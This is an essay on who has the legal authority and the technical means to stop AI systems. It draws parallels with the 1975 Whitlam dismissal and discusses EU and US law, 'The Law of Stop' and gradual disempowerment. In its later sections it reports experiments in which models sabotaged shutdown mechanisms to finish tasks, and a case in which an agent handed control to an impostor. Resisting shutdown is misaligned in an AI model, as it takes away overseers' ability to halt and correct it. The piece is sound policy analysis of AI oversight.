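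The department had no direct control over the models and relied on Anthropic to obey, as Kerr relied on public servants. Anthropic obeyed but disputed the order. OpenAI likewise delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request and under protest, although the agreements behind the request were voluntary.

The European Commission has clearer powers over the most advanced models, and it dates these powers from 2 August 2026. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern a model's availability on the market, and no public authority can use the stop button that Article 14 requires.

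Hugging Face, the target of the July attack, detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before it knew where the agents came from. It needed no authority over OpenAI's agents to do this, and OpenAI had no power to prevent it from doing so. But a target can protect only itself, and only if it notices the attack.

| Holder | Authority to stop | Technical access | Who could end the holder's role or power |
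|---|---|---|---|
| Employee overseer under the EU AI Act | Assigned by the operator | Yes, once the rules apply | The operator |
| Data protection officer | None over the system | None needed for the role | The operator, but not for doing the job |
| Evaluator inside a lab, under contract | None | Can inspect, but not halt | The company, when the contract allows |
| US Commerce Department | Borrowed from export controls | Through the company | The president, Congress or the courts |
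| European Commission | Over a model's availability | Through the provider | EU lawmakers or courts |
| Target of an attack | Over its own systems | Yes, at its own end | Not the attacker's operator |

### The remedy in *The Law of Stop*

Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping an AI system is as much a legal and institutional problem as an engineering one. The law has to settle who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it, whose knowledge counts and what is technically possible.

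For the study, two language models from different companies classified incidents using public reports of harm from the AI Incident Database. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents analysed. Where a stop had been possible but absent, cases such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while cases involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical capacity.

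The 80 per cent figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is. A database of harms will usually omit cases in which someone stopped the system in time, just as histories of constitutional crises omit quiet warnings that worked.

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven contained a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, were aimed at an AI system in operation. An agent may depend on a model, on a separate program that carries out the model's instructions, on other companies' services and on several sets of servers. Different firms may control these parts, so halting one can leave the others running. No law in the survey covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

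The proposed remedy has two layers. The first would make a stop more likely to work:

- Every company that controls part of a system would have to maintain the means to stop that part, and to agree on a joint plan before the system went into use.
- A public agency could order companies that supply computing power or host models to interrupt a specified activity, where this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm.
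- Regulators and outside evaluators would have enforceable access to the evidence.

The second layer is for when a stop fails. Equipment under an agent's control would have a manual stop that anyone present could use. Hospitals and banks would have to keep a minimum service going without AI. Some actions, such as large payments, would take effect only after a delay, and essential records would be kept where the agent could not alter them.

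The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would fill large gaps in the authority and access needed to stop an AI system, but it would do less to protect the person giving the order from being removed. That person would be the secretary of homeland security. An AI company cannot remove a cabinet secretary, but the president can, and a company with friends in the White House could ask the president to do so.

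### Could a government abuse the power?

A government able to stop any AI system could use the power to punish a company that criticised it or to help a favoured competitor. The June order is not proof that this happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. That is a different worry, that rules written with the help of today's leading companies might keep new ones out.

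Stopping a system can also do harm. The June withdrawal took Mythos 5 away from people using it to defend computer networks, and stopping a system that helps run a power grid could be much worse. A stop command can also come from the wrong person. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down and handed over control to a stranger posing as its owner.

For these reasons, the emergency orders proposed in *The Law of Stop* would have to identify the activity, give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and set the conditions for starting again. Companies could seek prompt review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would get an answer within five days, though the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill applies only after a defined incident, so it might not have authorised the June order.

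Abuse of a stop power is a serious danger, but it is usually easier to reverse than the wrongful dismissal of a prime minister. Fable 5 came back in under three weeks, while Whitlam never returned to office. That is a reason to allow stops on weaker evidence than a dismissal would need, provided they really are temporary. A power without that limit can be overused, as it was in Pakistan, where presidents used their power of dismissal four times in eight years.

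### Where the constitutional parallel breaks down

Kerr's decision took away Whitlam's standing to ask for his recall. An operator keeps its powers when an employee stops its AI system, so it can restart the system the same day and replace the employee the next. The employee therefore gains little by acting first and in secret, unless a short halt is enough to prevent the harm. The employee's position is closer to that of Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor, whose superior could respond after seeing what he did. The greater danger in that position is that the employee will comply quietly for fear of the response.

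An operator can also leave the overseer in place and redesign the system so that the override no longer works. By contrast, when a prime minister removes a governor-general, the office keeps its powers and the successor may use them. When Pakistan's Constituent Assembly tried to take those powers away in 1954, it had to act in public, and the governor-general could respond. An operator can change software privately, and may weaken the overseer without intending to. A routine upgrade might make a system too fast for anyone to check, or move part of its work beyond the reach of the old stop button.

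EU law partly covers this. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, including making the system stoppable. But Perez points out that the original developer may still run the underlying model, so the legal duty can pass to a company less able to stop it. Testing the override after every significant change would protect more directly, especially if someone outside the operator saw the results.

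The system itself may also resist. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs in order to finish a task. Those situations were artificial, and a benchmark built from more realistic ones found that models resisted shutdown in about 16 per cent of cases. Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use. Even so, governors-general never faced this risk, because a letter of dismissal cannot interfere with its own signing.

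Some researchers want AI processors to keep working only if a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. This is more like parliament's control of supply than the reserve powers, because a government has to stop spending unless parliament renews its money. Whoever controlled the renewals could stop the system by doing nothing, so they would not need the courage to act. But a power to withhold can also be used to coerce, as it was when the Senate refused to pass the budget in 1975, and someone would still have to decide who controlled the renewals.

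An override can also lose its value without anyone removing the holder or changing the controls. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI replaces more people in these roles, institutions could keep their elections, boards and human approvals but have less reason to respond to them. By the same reasoning, an overseer might keep a working stop button that nobody dares to press because the operator has come to depend so heavily on the system.

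The monarchy has kept formal authority after losing real influence. The King still appoints Australia's governor-general, but George V objected to Isaacs in 1930 and Isaacs still got the post. Formal authority can still have force, however, as when Kerr dismissed Whitlam using a power that many people had thought obsolete. The dismissal worked because public servants accepted it. OpenAI's employees similarly had influence in 2023 because the company could not easily run without them. If AI systems did most of an operator's work, the operator would need the cooperation of far fewer people, and whether an order to stop took effect might depend on whoever controlled those systems.
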